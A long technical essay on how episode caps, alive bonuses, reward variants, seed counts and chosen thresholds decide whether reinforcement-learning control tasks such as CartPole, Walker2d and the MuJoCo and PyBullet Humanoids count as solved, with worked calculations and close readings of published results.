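Running more seeds measures how often a method passes one fixed task. Other experiments keep the method and change the task, for example by lowering the episode cap or the alive bonus, which is the reward a robot gets for staying on its feet. These changes alone can move a score across its threshold.

### CartPole's two thresholds

CartPole version 0 stops each episode after 200 steps and has a registered threshold of 195. Version 1 stops after 500 steps and has a threshold of 475. According to Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, the longer cap was the only change to the task itself. The reward is 1 per step in both versions, so the return is the number of steps before the pole falls, the cart leaves the track or the episode reaches its cap. If the maintainers had kept the threshold of 195, a policy could have passed version 1 by lasting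 less than 40% of the maximum episode length.

An older copy of Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* gives the reward thresholds as 200 and 500, but those are the episode caps. If they were the thresholds, a policy would have to reach the cap in every evaluation episode to solve the task. EnvPool's *Classic Control* confirms the lower thresholds of 195 and 475.

A policy can pass either threshold and fail the other, even though both thresholds are close to the maximum, at 97.5% and 95%. The table shows three invented policies.

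| Policy | Average in version 0 | Reaches 195? | Average in version 1 | Reaches 475? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lets the cart drift off the track at step 300 | 200 | yes | 300 | no |
| has a 1 in 4000 chance of failing at each step | 195.1 | yes | 470 | no |
| fails at step 10 in 5% of episodes, otherwise never | 190.5 | no | 475.5 | yes |

The short cap hides the first policy's drift completely. The longer cap favours the third policy because its long successes outweigh its early failures.

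Users can also switch CartPole to another reward, which gives 0 for each ordinary step and −1 for the step on which the policy fails. The threshold then becomes 0, so a policy that fails in even one of 100 evaluation episodes misses it. The third policy would no longer pass version 1, although it balances the pole as well as before.

### From a fall rate to a score

A walking robot may fall only occasionally, and the cap determines how much those falls cost. Suppose a robot earns *r* points per step and has the same small chance *h* of falling at every step. It is certain to take its first step, takes its second with probability 1 − *h*, its third with probability (1 − *h*)², and so on up to the cap of *H* steps. Adding these probabilities and multiplying by *r* gives

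expected return = *r* × (1 − (1 − *h*)^*H*) / *h*

A MuJoCo Humanoid moving at 1.6 metres per second earns a reward of *r* = 7 per step before penalties. If its chance of falling at each step is *h* = 0.001, it survives 200 steps in 82% of episodes and 1000 steps in 37%. Its expected return is about 1270 under a 200-step cap and 4430 under a 1000-step cap. A researcher who tested it for 200 steps and multiplied the result by five would report about 6350, which is above 6000 and far above the robot's expected 1000-step return.

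If the robot earns the same reward on every step, multiplying the 200-step return by five is exact when it never falls and too high when it does. Even if every fall came from a bad start, and every robot still upright at step 200 stayed up to the end, the true return would be about 5850. In practice, robots also start from rest and earn less while they speed up, which pushes the estimate down.

Short tests also make good and poor walkers score more alike. To reach a return of 6000 over 1000 steps at 7 points per step, the robot would have to cut its chance of falling to about 0.00032 per step. That improvement would raise its 1000-step return by 36%, but its 200-step return by only 7%.

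The cap also determines how fast a robot has to walk to reach the threshold, because the threshold is a fixed total. The table gives the average speed a robot needs if it never falls, ignoring penalties. The PyBullet figures assume that its humanoid kept Roboschool's reward weights.

| Episode cap | MuJoCo Humanoid, 6000 | PyBullet Humanoid, 3500 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.6 m/s | 5.0 m/s |
| 800 | 2.0 m/s | 2.4 m/s |
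| 1000 | 0.8 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 1200 | none | 0.9 m/s |
| 1750 | none | none |

If episodes were capped at 1200 steps, a MuJoCo Humanoid would collect 6000 points from the alive bonus by standing still. With a cap of 200 steps, it would have to run at 20 metres per second to earn the same score.

### Training under one cap and testing under another

A researcher can use one episode cap for training and another for scoring. The training cap affects what the robot learns, and the scoring cap affects how well it must perform to reach the threshold. This distinction matters for a 200-step setting on the PyBullet Humanoid, which a later section examines.

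To save computing time, Salimans and colleagues stopped all training episodes at the same number of steps and adjusted this cap as training went on. Their method collects results from many simulated robots before it updates the policy, so a few long episodes can leave most processors idle. A cap of twice the average episode length keeps the processors busy at least half the time. Returns from these capped episodes cannot be compared with the threshold of 6000. For example, a robot that earns 7 points per step would score at most 2800 under a cap of 400.

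Short training episodes can also teach the wrong behaviour. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes tasks that really end at a fixed time from tasks in which the robot should keep going indefinitely. In the second kind, the cap is used only to return the robot to the start regularly, so that it gathers more varied experience.

"Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" (Pardo et al., 2018) first treated the time limit as part of the task and gave PPO the remaining time as an extra input. Across 19 MuJoCo tasks, with ten seeds each, this version improved greatly on ordinary PPO in several. On Walker2d and the Humanoid, ordinary PPO often kept pace at first and then levelled off. As its policies improved, more episodes reached the time limit, so similar situations sometimes led to much less reward because little time was left, and ordinary PPO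 did not have the remaining time as an input.

On Hopper with 300-step episodes, the version that received the remaining time as input learned to leap forward just before the end. Pardo and colleagues called this a "photo finish". The leap adds distance and raises the return, but the robot would fall if the simulation continued. A threshold set for 300 steps would therefore favor a policy that cannot keep hopping.

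For tasks without a real end, Pardo and colleagues changed how PPO learns from the last step of an episode. Many methods estimate the value of a situation, which is the total reward expected to follow it, with later rewards counting for slightly less. With the common discount factor of 0.99, each reward counts for 1% less than the one a step earlier. If a robot will earn 7 points per step indefinitely, the value of its situation is 7 / (1 − 0.99) = 700 points. After a fall, the value is 0. If the robot only runs out of time, the correct value is still 700, but a method that treats the time limit as a fall uses 0.

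Pardo and colleagues corrected this error, trained PPO on Hopper and Walker2d in episodes of 300 steps, and tested it in episodes of up to a million steps. The corrected version clearly outperformed ordinary PPO. On Hopper, it learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time, even when its training episodes lasted only 200 steps. An agent can therefore learn a lasting gait under a short training cap, provided that the method handles the time limit correctly.

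Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, tested the same correction with another method, TD3, on PyBullet robots, repeating each experiment ten times. The correction helped most on Ant and HalfCheetah, whose episodes reach the time limit more easily.

The error was common because older versions of Gym used a single signal for the end of an episode and stored the reason in a separate record that many programmers overlooked. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that only one of the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" in July 2022 handled time limits correctly. Gym 0.26 introduced separate signals for a fall and a time-out. The developers rejected designs that would have let old programs run unchanged, because those programs would have kept making the error without warning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026)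 calls the distinction between the two endings the most consequential implementation detail. Some older reports that a method failed to solve a task may be due to this error.

Another remedy is to let training episodes run past the nominal cap. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) calculates how much longer they must run for the missing future reward to become negligible. If rewards are at most *r*, the discount factor is *γ*, and the episode runs *n* steps past the cap, the missing part is at most

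*r* × *γ*^*n* / (1 − *γ*)

With rewards of up to 7 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the episode would have to run 459 steps longer to bring this below 7 points, or 1% of the 700 in the earlier example.

Other researchers shorten episodes to save training data. Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Multitask Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning with Long and Short Episodes*, describe an earlier method by Fuks and colleagues that trained on progressively longer episodes and started each stage from the best policies of the last. Zhang and colleagues warned that a policy could become too specialised for short episodes. Their own method trains on short and full-length episodes together, measures how well policies from the short tasks do on the full task, and gives less computing time to short tasks that do not help. In their experiments on Gym control tasks, it needed less data than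 recent methods of the same family.

### Testing without a cap

Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, removed the time limit from five MuJoCo running tasks. When a robot fell, the software returned it to the start, subtracted 10 points, and let it continue. They trained four methods ten times each in two ways, either including the rewards that came after a restart or counting only those before the fall, as in ordinary episodes. They then ran all the policies for 10,000 steps.

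The table shows their results for two methods on the Humanoid. The last column gives the estimated return in ordinary 1000-step episodes, based on the formula above and assuming that falls are equally likely at every step.

| Method | Rewards counted in training | Reward per step | Falls in 10,000 steps | Estimated 1000-step return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | before and after falls | 8.01 | 163.5 | 500 |
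| SAC | before the fall only | 6.16 | 1.4 | 5700 |
| TD3 | before and after falls | 7.92 | 111.6 | 700 |
| TD3 | before the fall only | 5.67 | 0.4 | 5600 |

The policies that fell often earned more reward per step than the careful ones. They had learned to run aggressively despite the restarts, since each fall lost them only 10 points. An ordinary episode ends at the first fall, so the same policies would score about a tenth as much as the careful ones. The ranking depends on whether the score includes rewards earned after a fall.

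A larger penalty for falling can also change whether a task counts as solved. Wan and colleagues trained SAC with penalties of 1 and 100 points. On the Humanoid, its reward per step, excluding the penalties, was almost the same (7.64 and 7.61), but the number of falls dropped from 215 to 2.2. By the same estimate, the 1000-step return rises from about 350 to 6800, well past the usual threshold. But with the larger penalty, PPO's Humanoid policies still fell 112 times, and SAC's average number of falls on Walker2d rose, although the results varied so much between runs that this may be chance.

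### Removing the alive bonus

The alive bonus also discourages falling, and Mania and colleagues found that it led their method to produce policies that kept the robot standing still for 1000 steps. They thought these policies were probably local optima, meaning that small changes made them worse even though much better policies existed.

With the alive bonus, a standing humanoid's return drops from about 5000 to 375 if a change to its policy makes it lurch forward at 2 metres per second and fall after 50 steps. Without the bonus, standing still earns nothing and the lurch earns 125, so the change raises the return, and the method can keep it and build on it.

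For this reason, Mania and colleagues trained without the bonus and restored it only for testing. They suggested that the designers had included the bonus to help methods that choose actions partly at random. Robots controlled by these methods move constantly, so they can discover walking without first giving up a safe standing position. Mania and colleagues' own policies did not choose actions at random.

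Reda and colleagues found the opposite effect with TD3 on PyBullet's Walker2D. They trained it with alive bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step and tested every policy without the bonus to keep the comparison fair. The default value of 1 gave by far the best results. With no bonus, the robot learned to fall forward, and with a bonus of 5, it learned to balance without taking a step.

The two experiments used different simulators, robots and learning methods, so they do not show which difference matters most. But they show that a bonus that suits one method can prevent another from learning to walk. A low reported pass rate under the standard reward may be due to a poor match between the method and the bonus.

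Policies can also learn to stand still for other reasons. On Hopper, Pardo and colleagues found that PPO sometimes learned to stay in place and collect the bonus when they weighted future rewards the same as immediate ones. Reda and colleagues saw the same behavior in policies that choose target joint angles instead of torques, because a fixed set of angles is enough to hold a standing pose. To avoid this, they began training from widely varied starting poses and returned to the usual start once the policies had learned a basic gait.

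In the tasks without a time limit, where a fallen robot continues after a restart, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change how policies rank, but it can make learning harder. When Wan and colleagues added 100, almost every method did much worse. On the Humanoid, DDPG (an older method), TD3 and SAC ended up below a random policy. With a discount factor of 0.99, the extra 100 adds about 10,000 to the value of every state, which makes the much smaller differences between good and bad states hard to learn.

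Wan and colleagues reduced the problem by subtracting a running estimate of the average reward. On the Humanoid, this also helped without the added 100 points, improving three of the four methods by 58% to 110% and PPO by 13%, measured from the level of a random policy. The Humanoid's standard alive bonus of 5 per step may explain part of the gain, though they did not test the bonus separately.

The alive bonus's effect also depends on the rule that ends an episode after a fall. In *Can we hop in general?* (2024), Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton removed that rule from Gym's Hopper and trained several methods with 30 seeds each. SAC scored about the same as before, and so did ALM, which learns to predict the results of its actions. MBPO, another predictive method, struggled. On the DeepMind Control Suite's Hopper, which never ends an episode early and gives no reward to a fallen robot, SAC did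 poorly and ALM and MBPO got no reward. That version also has an extra joint and a different reward, so the early-ending rule explains only part of the gap.

### Naming the reward behind a score

Papers have to state whether a score includes the alive bonus, because they may use one reward for training and another for testing. Without the bonus, a walk that just reaches 6000 on the MuJoCo Humanoid would score 1000, and a return of 6000 would require 4.8 metres per second before penalties. On PyBullet, with Roboschool's weights, a score of 3500 would require 3.5 metres per second instead of 1.5. Mania and colleagues trained without the bonus, so a learning curve recorded during their training would look like a failure when compared with a threshold meant for the standard reward.

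Researchers also add terms that act as an alive bonus under other names. Every 200,000 training steps, Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PhySA*, had an AI model that interprets images rate how good a simulated humanoid's walk looked. They then added the same small amount, based on the smoothed rating, to every step until the next rating. A rating of 6 adds 0.05 per step whatever the robot does, so the term rewards survival and cannot favour a particular posture. Fu and colleagues recognised this, and found that removing the term from their full system had no measurable effect. Over a full episode it could add or subtract up to 250 points, enough to change whether a result near the threshold counts as solved if the score included it.

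Their main reward also targets a speed of 0.5 metres per second. A robot that does this perfectly would score only about 5625 with Gymnasium's standard Humanoid reward, so it would fall short of the 6000 threshold despite doing exactly what its training rewarded. In practice, their robots fell after an average of 123.5 steps, or about 1.9 seconds.

*Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), in which an AI agent tuned the training of a simulated four-legged robot, warns that total rewards can mislead when experiments use different reward weights. It also reports the share of episodes in which the robot reached the episode cap, which was above 97% for the best settings. This share depends on the length of the cap but not on the size of the alive bonus. If the chance of falling is the same at every step, a robot that survives 97% of 200-step episodes would survive about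 86% of 1000-step episodes.

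## What published papers count as solved

Researchers can also change whether a task counts as solved by choosing a different threshold. If a task has no registered threshold, each group has to choose one. Researchers have used at least four for Walker2d, a two-legged robot simulated in two dimensions, and the highest is almost three times the lowest.

### Four thresholds for Walker2d

In Walker2d, the robot earns 1 point per step for staying up, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a small penalty for effort. Before penalties, a robot that never falls scores 1000 for a full episode of 1000 steps (8 seconds), plus 1000 for each metre per second of average speed.

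The lowest threshold, 1500, comes from *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*. The researchers converted neural-network policies into decision trees, which are if-then rules that people can read, and then pruned the trees to shorten them. They derived the threshold from the reward formula. A robot collects 1000 by staying up, so reaching 1500 requires another 0.5 per step from moving, which they took to imply "constant and stable locomotion". They also advised caution, because the reward for movement has no upper limit.

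Their reasoning assumes that the robot never falls. A robot that runs at 3 metres per second earns 4 points per step, so it reaches 1500 after 375 steps, or 3 seconds, even if it then falls. On version 3 of the task, their unpruned tree averaged 1815 ± 1061, while the network it imitated averaged 3917 ± 401. If the figure after ± is the standard deviation between episodes, and the returns roughly follow a bell curve, the tree scored below 1500 in about 38% of its episodes, even though its average passes.

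SLM Lab's *Continuous Benchmark*, the published test results of a reinforcement-learning software package, sets a target of above 3500 on version 5. Mania and colleagues used the other two thresholds in their 2018 comparisons on version 1. They took 4390 from Rajeswaran and colleagues, and used 3830.03 to compare their method with that of Salimans and colleagues. The decimals suggest that 3830.03 is a measured score. TRPO needed between 4.56 and 5.00 million steps to reach each of the four thresholds in that comparison, so they are probably the scores TRPO reached after about 5 million steps, and passing one would mean matching TRPO's 2017 performance.

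In early 2026, SLM Lab tested PPO, SAC and CrossQ (a faster variant of SAC) on Walker2d. The table compares their scores with each threshold. The speeds ignore penalties and assume that the robot never falls.

| Threshold | Task version | Speed needed | PPO: 4378.62 | CrossQ: 4389.62 | SAC: 3123.66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 3 | 0.5 m/s | pass | pass | pass |
| 3500 | 5 | 2.5 m/s | pass | pass | fail |
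| 3830.03 | 1 | 2.8 m/s | pass | pass | fail |
| 4390 | 1 | 3.4 m/s | fail | fail | fail |

All three methods solve Walker2d by the lowest threshold, but none does by the highest. CrossQ misses 4390 by 0.38 points, so rounding its score to a whole number would turn the miss into a pass. SLM Lab labels SAC's result "close", its term for scores above 80% of the target.

Each score is the mean of only four runs. *CRAX* measured an interval of about ±22% of the mean for five runs. Its tasks are different, so this is only a rough guide, but it would put PPO's score between about 3420 and 5340, a range that contains three of the four thresholds.

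The task versions differ too. According to SLM Lab, users should expect scores 10% to 30% lower on version 5 of the MuJoCo tasks than on version 4. If the same gap separated version 5 from version 1, SAC's 3124 would correspond to a version 1 score between 3470 and 4460, which could miss or meet all three of the higher thresholds. But SLM Lab gives one range for every task, and the main change to Walker2d was to the friction of one foot, which may affect scores quite differently.

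### Training length and the averaging window

SLM Lab trained PPO for 10 million steps on Walker2d but SAC for only 3 million. SAC updates its networks more often per step, so it learns more from each step but runs more slowly. SLM Lab measured about 104 steps per second for SAC on this task and 700 for CrossQ, so 10 million steps of SAC would take more than a day. SLM Lab warns that scores may still have been rising when training stopped, so SAC might have passed 3500 with a longer run.

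The scoring rule probably lowered SAC's score as well. SLM Lab scores a run by its average over the last 100 checkpoints. It appears from its settings to record a checkpoint every 10,000 steps, so the average would cover the last million steps. That is the final tenth of PPO's training but the final third of SAC's, when SAC's policies may still have been improving quickly.

Whether a method meets a threshold can depend on how long it trains. On Walker2d, the best average of Mania and colleagues' own method rose from 894 after 1 million steps, below all four thresholds, to 4205 after 5 million, above three of them. PPO reached about 3500 at 1 million steps. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, reports that the ranking of methods trained on little data does not predict their ranking with plenty of data, and that a line of research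 drew incorrect conclusions as a result. Patterson and colleagues advise researchers to choose a training length that suits their question, whether about early learning or the best achievable policy, instead of copying earlier papers.

### SLM Lab's targets and the registered thresholds

SLM Lab sets its own targets even for tasks that have a registered threshold. The table compares these targets with the registered thresholds. Scores are rounded except where rounding would change whether a task counts as solved.

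| Task | Registered threshold | SLM Lab's target | PPO | SAC | CrossQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6000 | above 2000 | 2138 | 4943 | 4517 |
| HalfCheetah | 4800 | above 5000 | 6241 | 9815 | 8617 |
| Hopper | 3800 | about 2000 | 1654 | 1417 | 1169 |
| Swimmer | 360 | above 200 | 282 | 301 | 221 |
| InvertedPendulum | 950 | about 1000 | 949.94 | 928 | 878 |
| InvertedDoublePendulum | 9100 | about 8000 | 8384 | 9033 | 8027 |
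| Reacher | −3.75 | above −10 | −5.03 | −6.31 | −5.65 |
| Pusher | 0 | above −50 | −49.59 | −43.00 | −37.08 |

Of the 24 scores, 18 reach SLM Lab's target and only 3, all on HalfCheetah, reach the registered threshold. A reader who knows only that a method "solved Ant" cannot tell whether it scored 2100 or 6100. SLM Lab's target works better on Pusher, where no policy can reach the registered threshold. However, SLM Lab applies its labels loosely, marking all three Hopper scores as "close" although SAC reached only 71% of the target and CrossQ 58%.

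The Humanoid target is the least demanding. SLM Lab's threshold is more than 1000 points, which a robot can collect by standing for 200 steps, or 3 seconds. PPO (2661), SAC (1990) and CrossQ (1755) all pass. A robot that stood still for the whole episode would score about 5000, so these policies must often fall, probably within about 8 seconds on average for PPO and sooner for the others. SAC trained for only 1 million steps here. If SLM Lab recorded a checkpoint every 10,000 steps, SAC's score is an average over its entire training, including the beginning, when the robot could barely stand.

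### A new body or simulator

Researchers who change the robot cannot assume that an old threshold still applies. *GPU-Accelerated Robotic Simulation for Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used a humanoid with 28 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving, and 21 motorised joints. The usual MuJoCo Humanoid has 24 degrees of freedom, 17 motors and ball-shaped feet that cannot turn. The researchers chose the more complex body because its ankle joints allow more realistic running and turning. A common threshold for the simpler body was 6000, but they knew of no widely used threshold for theirs.

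The researchers chose 3000 for walking and 5000 for running, which they said correspond to speeds of roughly 2 and 4 metres per second. The reward formula is consistent with those speeds. At each step, the robot earns 2 for staying up, up to 0.55 for facing its target with an upright torso, and 1 for each metre per second. At 2 metres per second it earns 4.55 per step before penalties, so a score of 3000 implies penalties of about 1.55 per step. With the same penalties, running at 4 metres per second gives a score of 5000. Under a threshold of 6000, the robot would have needed to run at about 5 metres per second, compared with 0.8 for the MuJoCo Humanoid.

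These labels are more informative than "solved" because each one comes with a speed, but those speeds apply only to the simulator and reward used.

The same difficulty arises when a task keeps its name but moves to a new simulator. SLM Lab's older results include the Walker2d task from Roboschool, a set of tasks OpenAI has retired, on which the best of four methods averaged 1894. That score is above the 1500 threshold and below the other three, but these MuJoCo thresholds do not apply to it because OpenAI had retuned the Roboschool robot to walk more slowly.

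LabChameleon, the Brax user who asked for an agreed threshold, had humanoid policies that scored between the paper's 12,000 and the tutorial's 13,000, so they passed one threshold and failed the other, although they ran with a basic arm swing. The maintainer who replied pointed to a third set of figures, with scores of 6,000 to 8,000 after a million training steps. The maintainer added that Brax had changed considerably since then, and that finding a new threshold would require a separate analysis for each physics engine Brax can now use. Changes to a simulator can therefore make its thresholds obsolete.

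### Returns between 0 and 1000

The DeepMind Control Suite avoids part of this problem by keeping every return between 0 and 1000. Tassa and colleagues argued that this makes learning curves easier to interpret and allows averages across the whole suite. Falling does not end an episode, so every episode has the same length and a robot can get up and continue.

The tasks in "DeepMind Control Suite" were adjusted while being tested with learning methods, and those that no method solved were put into a separate set. The paper does not give a return at which a task counts as solved, so users have to pick one.

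Barkley, Zhang and Fridovich-Keil (2023), in *An Investigation of Time Reversal Symmetry in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a robot learns faster if its training data also includes its movements played backwards. To measure learning speed, they set return thresholds of 750 for swinging up a pole on a cart, 800 for making the Suite's walker stand and 600 for making it run. They took these from the returns that earlier papers had reported for solved tasks, explaining that methods seldom reach 1000 in practice. For a robot arm of their own design, they used 800 because policies with that return had given satisfactory results.

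These thresholds affect the paper's findings. The paper reports that the extra data let SAC solve the pole task with 50% fewer steps and eventually solve the walker's standing task, but not its running task. With a threshold of 900 for the pole, the saving might have been larger or smaller, depending on how far apart the learning curves with and without the extra data are at that score.

Even on a common scale, the same return can result from different behaviour. A walker scores 800 if it spends 200 steps getting up and then stands perfectly, or if it stands slightly too low throughout and earns 0.8 per step. On the cheetah task, where the reward rises in proportion to speed up to 10 metres per second, a return of 600 means an average of 6 metres per second. The scale measures how much of the designers' goal the robot achieved but does not set a threshold for calling the task solved.

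### Success scores in HumanoidBench

Benchmark designers can define "solved" themselves by publishing a success score for each task. *HumanoidBench* (Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) does this for 27 tasks, ranging from walking to unloading a truck. The tasks use a simulated Unitree H1, a commercial humanoid robot, fitted with two hands with movable fingers. Each learning curve has a dashed line that the paper describes as "qualitatively" indicating success. The paper tests four methods, most of them trained for about 48 hours per task, and all four stayed below the line on most tasks.

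This gives every user the same threshold, chosen by people who know the task. The scores also put tasks with very different reward scales on a common footing. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples*, normalise returns as follows:

normalised score = (return − random score) / (success score − random score)

The random score, which a robot earns by acting at random, is 273 on the crawling task. A method called MH-SAC scores 449, which is 64% of the success score of 700 but only 41% after normalisation.

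Liu and colleagues trained a single network, EZ-M, on many tasks at once. They report that it "solves or achieves SoTA results" (state of the art, the best so far) on 7 of 9 tasks for the robot without hands. EZ-M reached the success score on five of those seven tasks. On the other two, hurdles and a maze, it beat the other methods but fell short of the success score, with a normalised score of only 0.25 on the maze.

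The table applies the same count to EZ-M's two strongest competitors. The last two columns show the mean normalised score over the nine tasks, first uncapped and then with each score capped at 1.

| Method | Tasks at or above success score | Best result, but below success score | Average normalised score | Average, capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EZ-M | 5 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| BRC | 6 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
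| TD-MPC2 | 5 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

BRC solved more tasks than EZ-M. It also has the higher plain average, because it scored well above the success score on several tasks. EZ-M has the higher average when scores are capped at the success score, because it did much better on the hurdles. The ranking by average therefore depends on whether a method gets credit for exceeding the success score. EZ-M also needs far less computation, with 16 million parameters (adjustable numbers) compared with BRC's one billion.

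EZ-M's advantage is clearer on the tasks with hands attached. It reached the success score on 5 of 14 tasks, and BRC reached it on 3. Liu and colleagues claim 10 of 14 for EZ-M, but on five of those it again beat the other methods without reaching the success score.

The published score required for success can also differ between versions of a task. Liu and colleagues list 700 for crawling without hands and 800 for crawling with them. BRC scored 736 with hands, so it fails, though it would have passed under the 700 threshold.

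### How papers report their runs

Whether a task counts as solved also depends on how many runs a paper averages and how it shows the variation between them. The table compares six of the sources in this section.

| Source | Runs per method | Variation shown | Origin of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mania and colleagues, 2018 | 3, then 100 | standard deviation, then percentiles | mostly earlier papers |
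| Barkley and colleagues, 2023 | 10 | standard deviation | earlier papers, Gym, or own results |
| Sferrazza and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | standard deviation | own judgement as designers |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | 3 | 95% confidence interval | success score for each task |
| SLM Lab, 2026 | 4 | none beside the scores | own target |
| *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, 2026 | 1 trained network per task | a ± figure | registered threshold or own |

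The shaded bands in learning curves are easy to misread because papers draw them differently. Sferrazza and colleagues shade one standard deviation on each side of the mean, while Liu and colleagues shade a 95% confidence interval for the mean. With three runs, that interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations on each side, so the same runs would look far more consistent in a chart by Sferrazza and colleagues. With ten runs, the confidence interval is the narrower band, at about 0.7 standard deviations on each side.

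Broader reviews describe similar habits. In 2018 Mania and colleagues cited 15 papers as examples of the common practice of testing with fewer than ten seeds. In 2021 Agarwal and colleagues wrote that most published comparisons use single figures, such as a mean or median across tasks, without accounting for the uncertainty from having few runs. Patterson and colleagues consider five runs too few for strong claims in almost all cases, and 30 can be too few if the scores are heavily skewed. Five of the six sources in the table used fewer than five runs for at least some of their main results.

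*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) reports that Atari researchers have largely settled on scores relative to a human player, averaged over games and runs. They still differ in which games they include, and the choice can greatly change how methods rank. Tuning a method on one set of games and testing it on another has also become less common. Robot-control researchers must also choose which tasks to include, but they have no shared human baseline and often no shared threshold for "solved".

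Comparing papers can show which thresholds researchers use and how many runs they train, but not how often a method works, because task version, code and training length all vary between papers. Published results probably also overstate success, since a researcher whose method never reaches a threshold has less reason to write a paper about it.

The papers also depend on one another. Mania and colleagues copied most of their thresholds from Rajeswaran and colleagues, and estimated several competitors' scores from published charts. Barkley and colleagues took their Control Suite thresholds from earlier work. When many papers use the same threshold, most of them may have copied it.

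Trained policies are better evidence than published scores, because other researchers can test them again. SLM Lab has released its trained models, so anyone could run its Walker2d policies for 100 new episodes each, count the falls, and compare the results with all four thresholds.

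## Two well-known humanoid results read closely

In 2020 Toklu and colleagues trained a PyBullet humanoid to score above 3500, a threshold researchers rarely reported reaching. In 2017 Salimans and colleagues trained a MuJoCo humanoid to score above 6000 in ten minutes. The 2020 result concerns whether a method can learn a hard task at all, while the 2017 result is about speed. Both papers report the median of at most ten runs and omit details that a reader needs to interpret it.

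### The PyBullet Humanoid in 2020

In August 2020, Toklu and colleagues at the AI company NNAISENSE posted a paper introducing ClipUp, a rule that limits how far a policy may move in one update. They revised the paper that December. They used the PyBullet Humanoid as a stress test, with a small neural network of 3985 parameters as the policy. In each iteration, the method made 10,000 randomly altered copies of the policy, tried each one once on the task, and moved the policy toward the copies that did well. If the copies fell so early that they used fewer than 1.5 million simulation steps in total, the method added more copies, up to 80,000.

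Each run lasted 1000 iterations on a rented machine with 64 processors. The median score reached 3500 within 0.75 billion steps, or about 15 hours, and stayed mostly above 4000 after 1 billion steps, or about 24 hours. The chart shows the median of ten runs as a line, with shading from the worst run to the best.

The median of ten scores is the average of the middle two, so a median of at least 3500 means that at least five runs passed. The other five may have scored 3400 or 300. With five passes in ten runs, the 95% Wilson interval for the true pass rate is 24% to 76%. Toklu and colleagues set out to solve the task "reliably" and gave pass counts for their 30 MuJoCo runs with and without clipping, but not for these ten runs.

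The lower edge of the shading is the score of the worst run at each point in training. Where the edge lies above 3500, all ten runs pass, and the true pass rate is probably at least 70%. Where it lies far below, at least one run is failing, but the edge doesn't show how many. Ten runs may also miss the worst case, since an eleventh would have a one in eleven chance of scoring below all of them. The shading in the paper's MuJoCo charts covers one standard deviation on each side of the mean, so readers can't compare the widths of the two kinds of band.

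Each score averages 16 evaluation episodes. If returns vary between episodes as much as in the earlier Humanoid example, the median of ten such averages has a typical error of only about 110. Lucky evaluation episodes could not have kept the median above 4000 if its true value were below 3500, but they could have changed when it first reached 3500. The 15-hour figure is therefore less certain than the finding that the median passed 3500.

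### An easier task for training

Toklu and colleagues trained on an altered version of the task. They lowered the episode cap from 1000 steps to 200 and removed the alive bonus.

They shortened the episodes because they thought the hardest part was starting to walk. The ground is flat and has no random traps, so a robot that has found a steady gait meets nothing new after step 200. They removed the bonus because their MuJoCo policies had stood still to collect it, a problem Mania and colleagues had described, and they removed it in PyBullet too.

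The shorter cap also reduces computation. If 10,000 robots all stay upright, they use 2 million steps per iteration under a cap of 200 and 10 million under a cap of 1000. With full-length episodes and the same number of iterations, training would have taken about three days instead of 15 hours. Comparing the 0.75 billion steps with the figure for a method trained on 1000-step episodes therefore partly measures the difference in caps.

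Toklu and colleagues did not report PyBullet runs with the standard cap or the standard bonus, so their experiment cannot show how much either change helped. Reda and colleagues' results with TD3 show that removing the bonus can also do harm.

With short training episodes, late falls are also not penalized. A robot that would fall at step 250 gets as much reward in training as one that would walk forever. Only a longer test can distinguish them, and the paper does not state how long the tests were.

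### Which task did the tests use?

The paper also leaves open whether the test scores include the alive bonus. Each of the four possible combinations of cap and reward implies a different speed. The table gives the average speed a robot needs if it never falls, before penalties and assuming PyBullet kept Roboschool's reward weights.

| Test cap | Alive bonus in the score | Speed for 3500 | Speed for 4000 |
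|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | no | 17.5 m/s | 20 m/s |
| 200 | yes | 15.5 m/s | 18 m/s |
| 1000 | no | 3.5 m/s | 4 m/s |
| 1000 | yes | 1.5 m/s | 2 m/s |

A score of 3500 requires an average of 17.5 points per step over 200 steps, but only 3.5 over 1000. No human sprinter has reached even 15 metres per second, and the simulated robot would also lose points for the energy it used. The tests therefore almost certainly ran for more than 200 steps, most likely up to the task's standard cap of 1000.

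This also partly answers the worry about late falls. A robot running at 5 metres per second earns 7 points per step with the bonus, so it needs about 570 steps to score 4000, or 800 without the bonus. The typical policy must have kept going for well over twice the length of its training episodes, as Toklu and colleagues expected.

The evidence on whether scores include the alive bonus is less direct. NNAISENSE's *PGPElib*, a code library the company released with the paper, comes with trained policies and a score for each. The PyBullet humanoid scores 4853 and the MuJoCo humanoid 10,184. If the MuJoCo score includes the bonus, the robot covered about 62 metres in 15 seconds, or 4.1 metres per second. If it does not, the robot covered 122 metres at 8.1 metres per second. That is far faster than the best policies of Mania and colleagues, so the score almost certainly includes the bonus. The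 same researchers probably scored their PyBullet policies the same way. If so, the PyBullet humanoid moves at about 2.9 metres per second or somewhat more.

The library's documentation gives neither the test cap nor the test reward. NNAISENSE describes the library as a "clean re-implementation" of the algorithms in the paper, so its default settings would be good but not conclusive evidence about the original experiments. Anyone with the library can narrow the question by running the saved PyBullet policy for 1000 steps, with and without the bonus, and checking which total comes close to 4853. The test conditions remain unsettled until someone does this or the researchers state their protocol.

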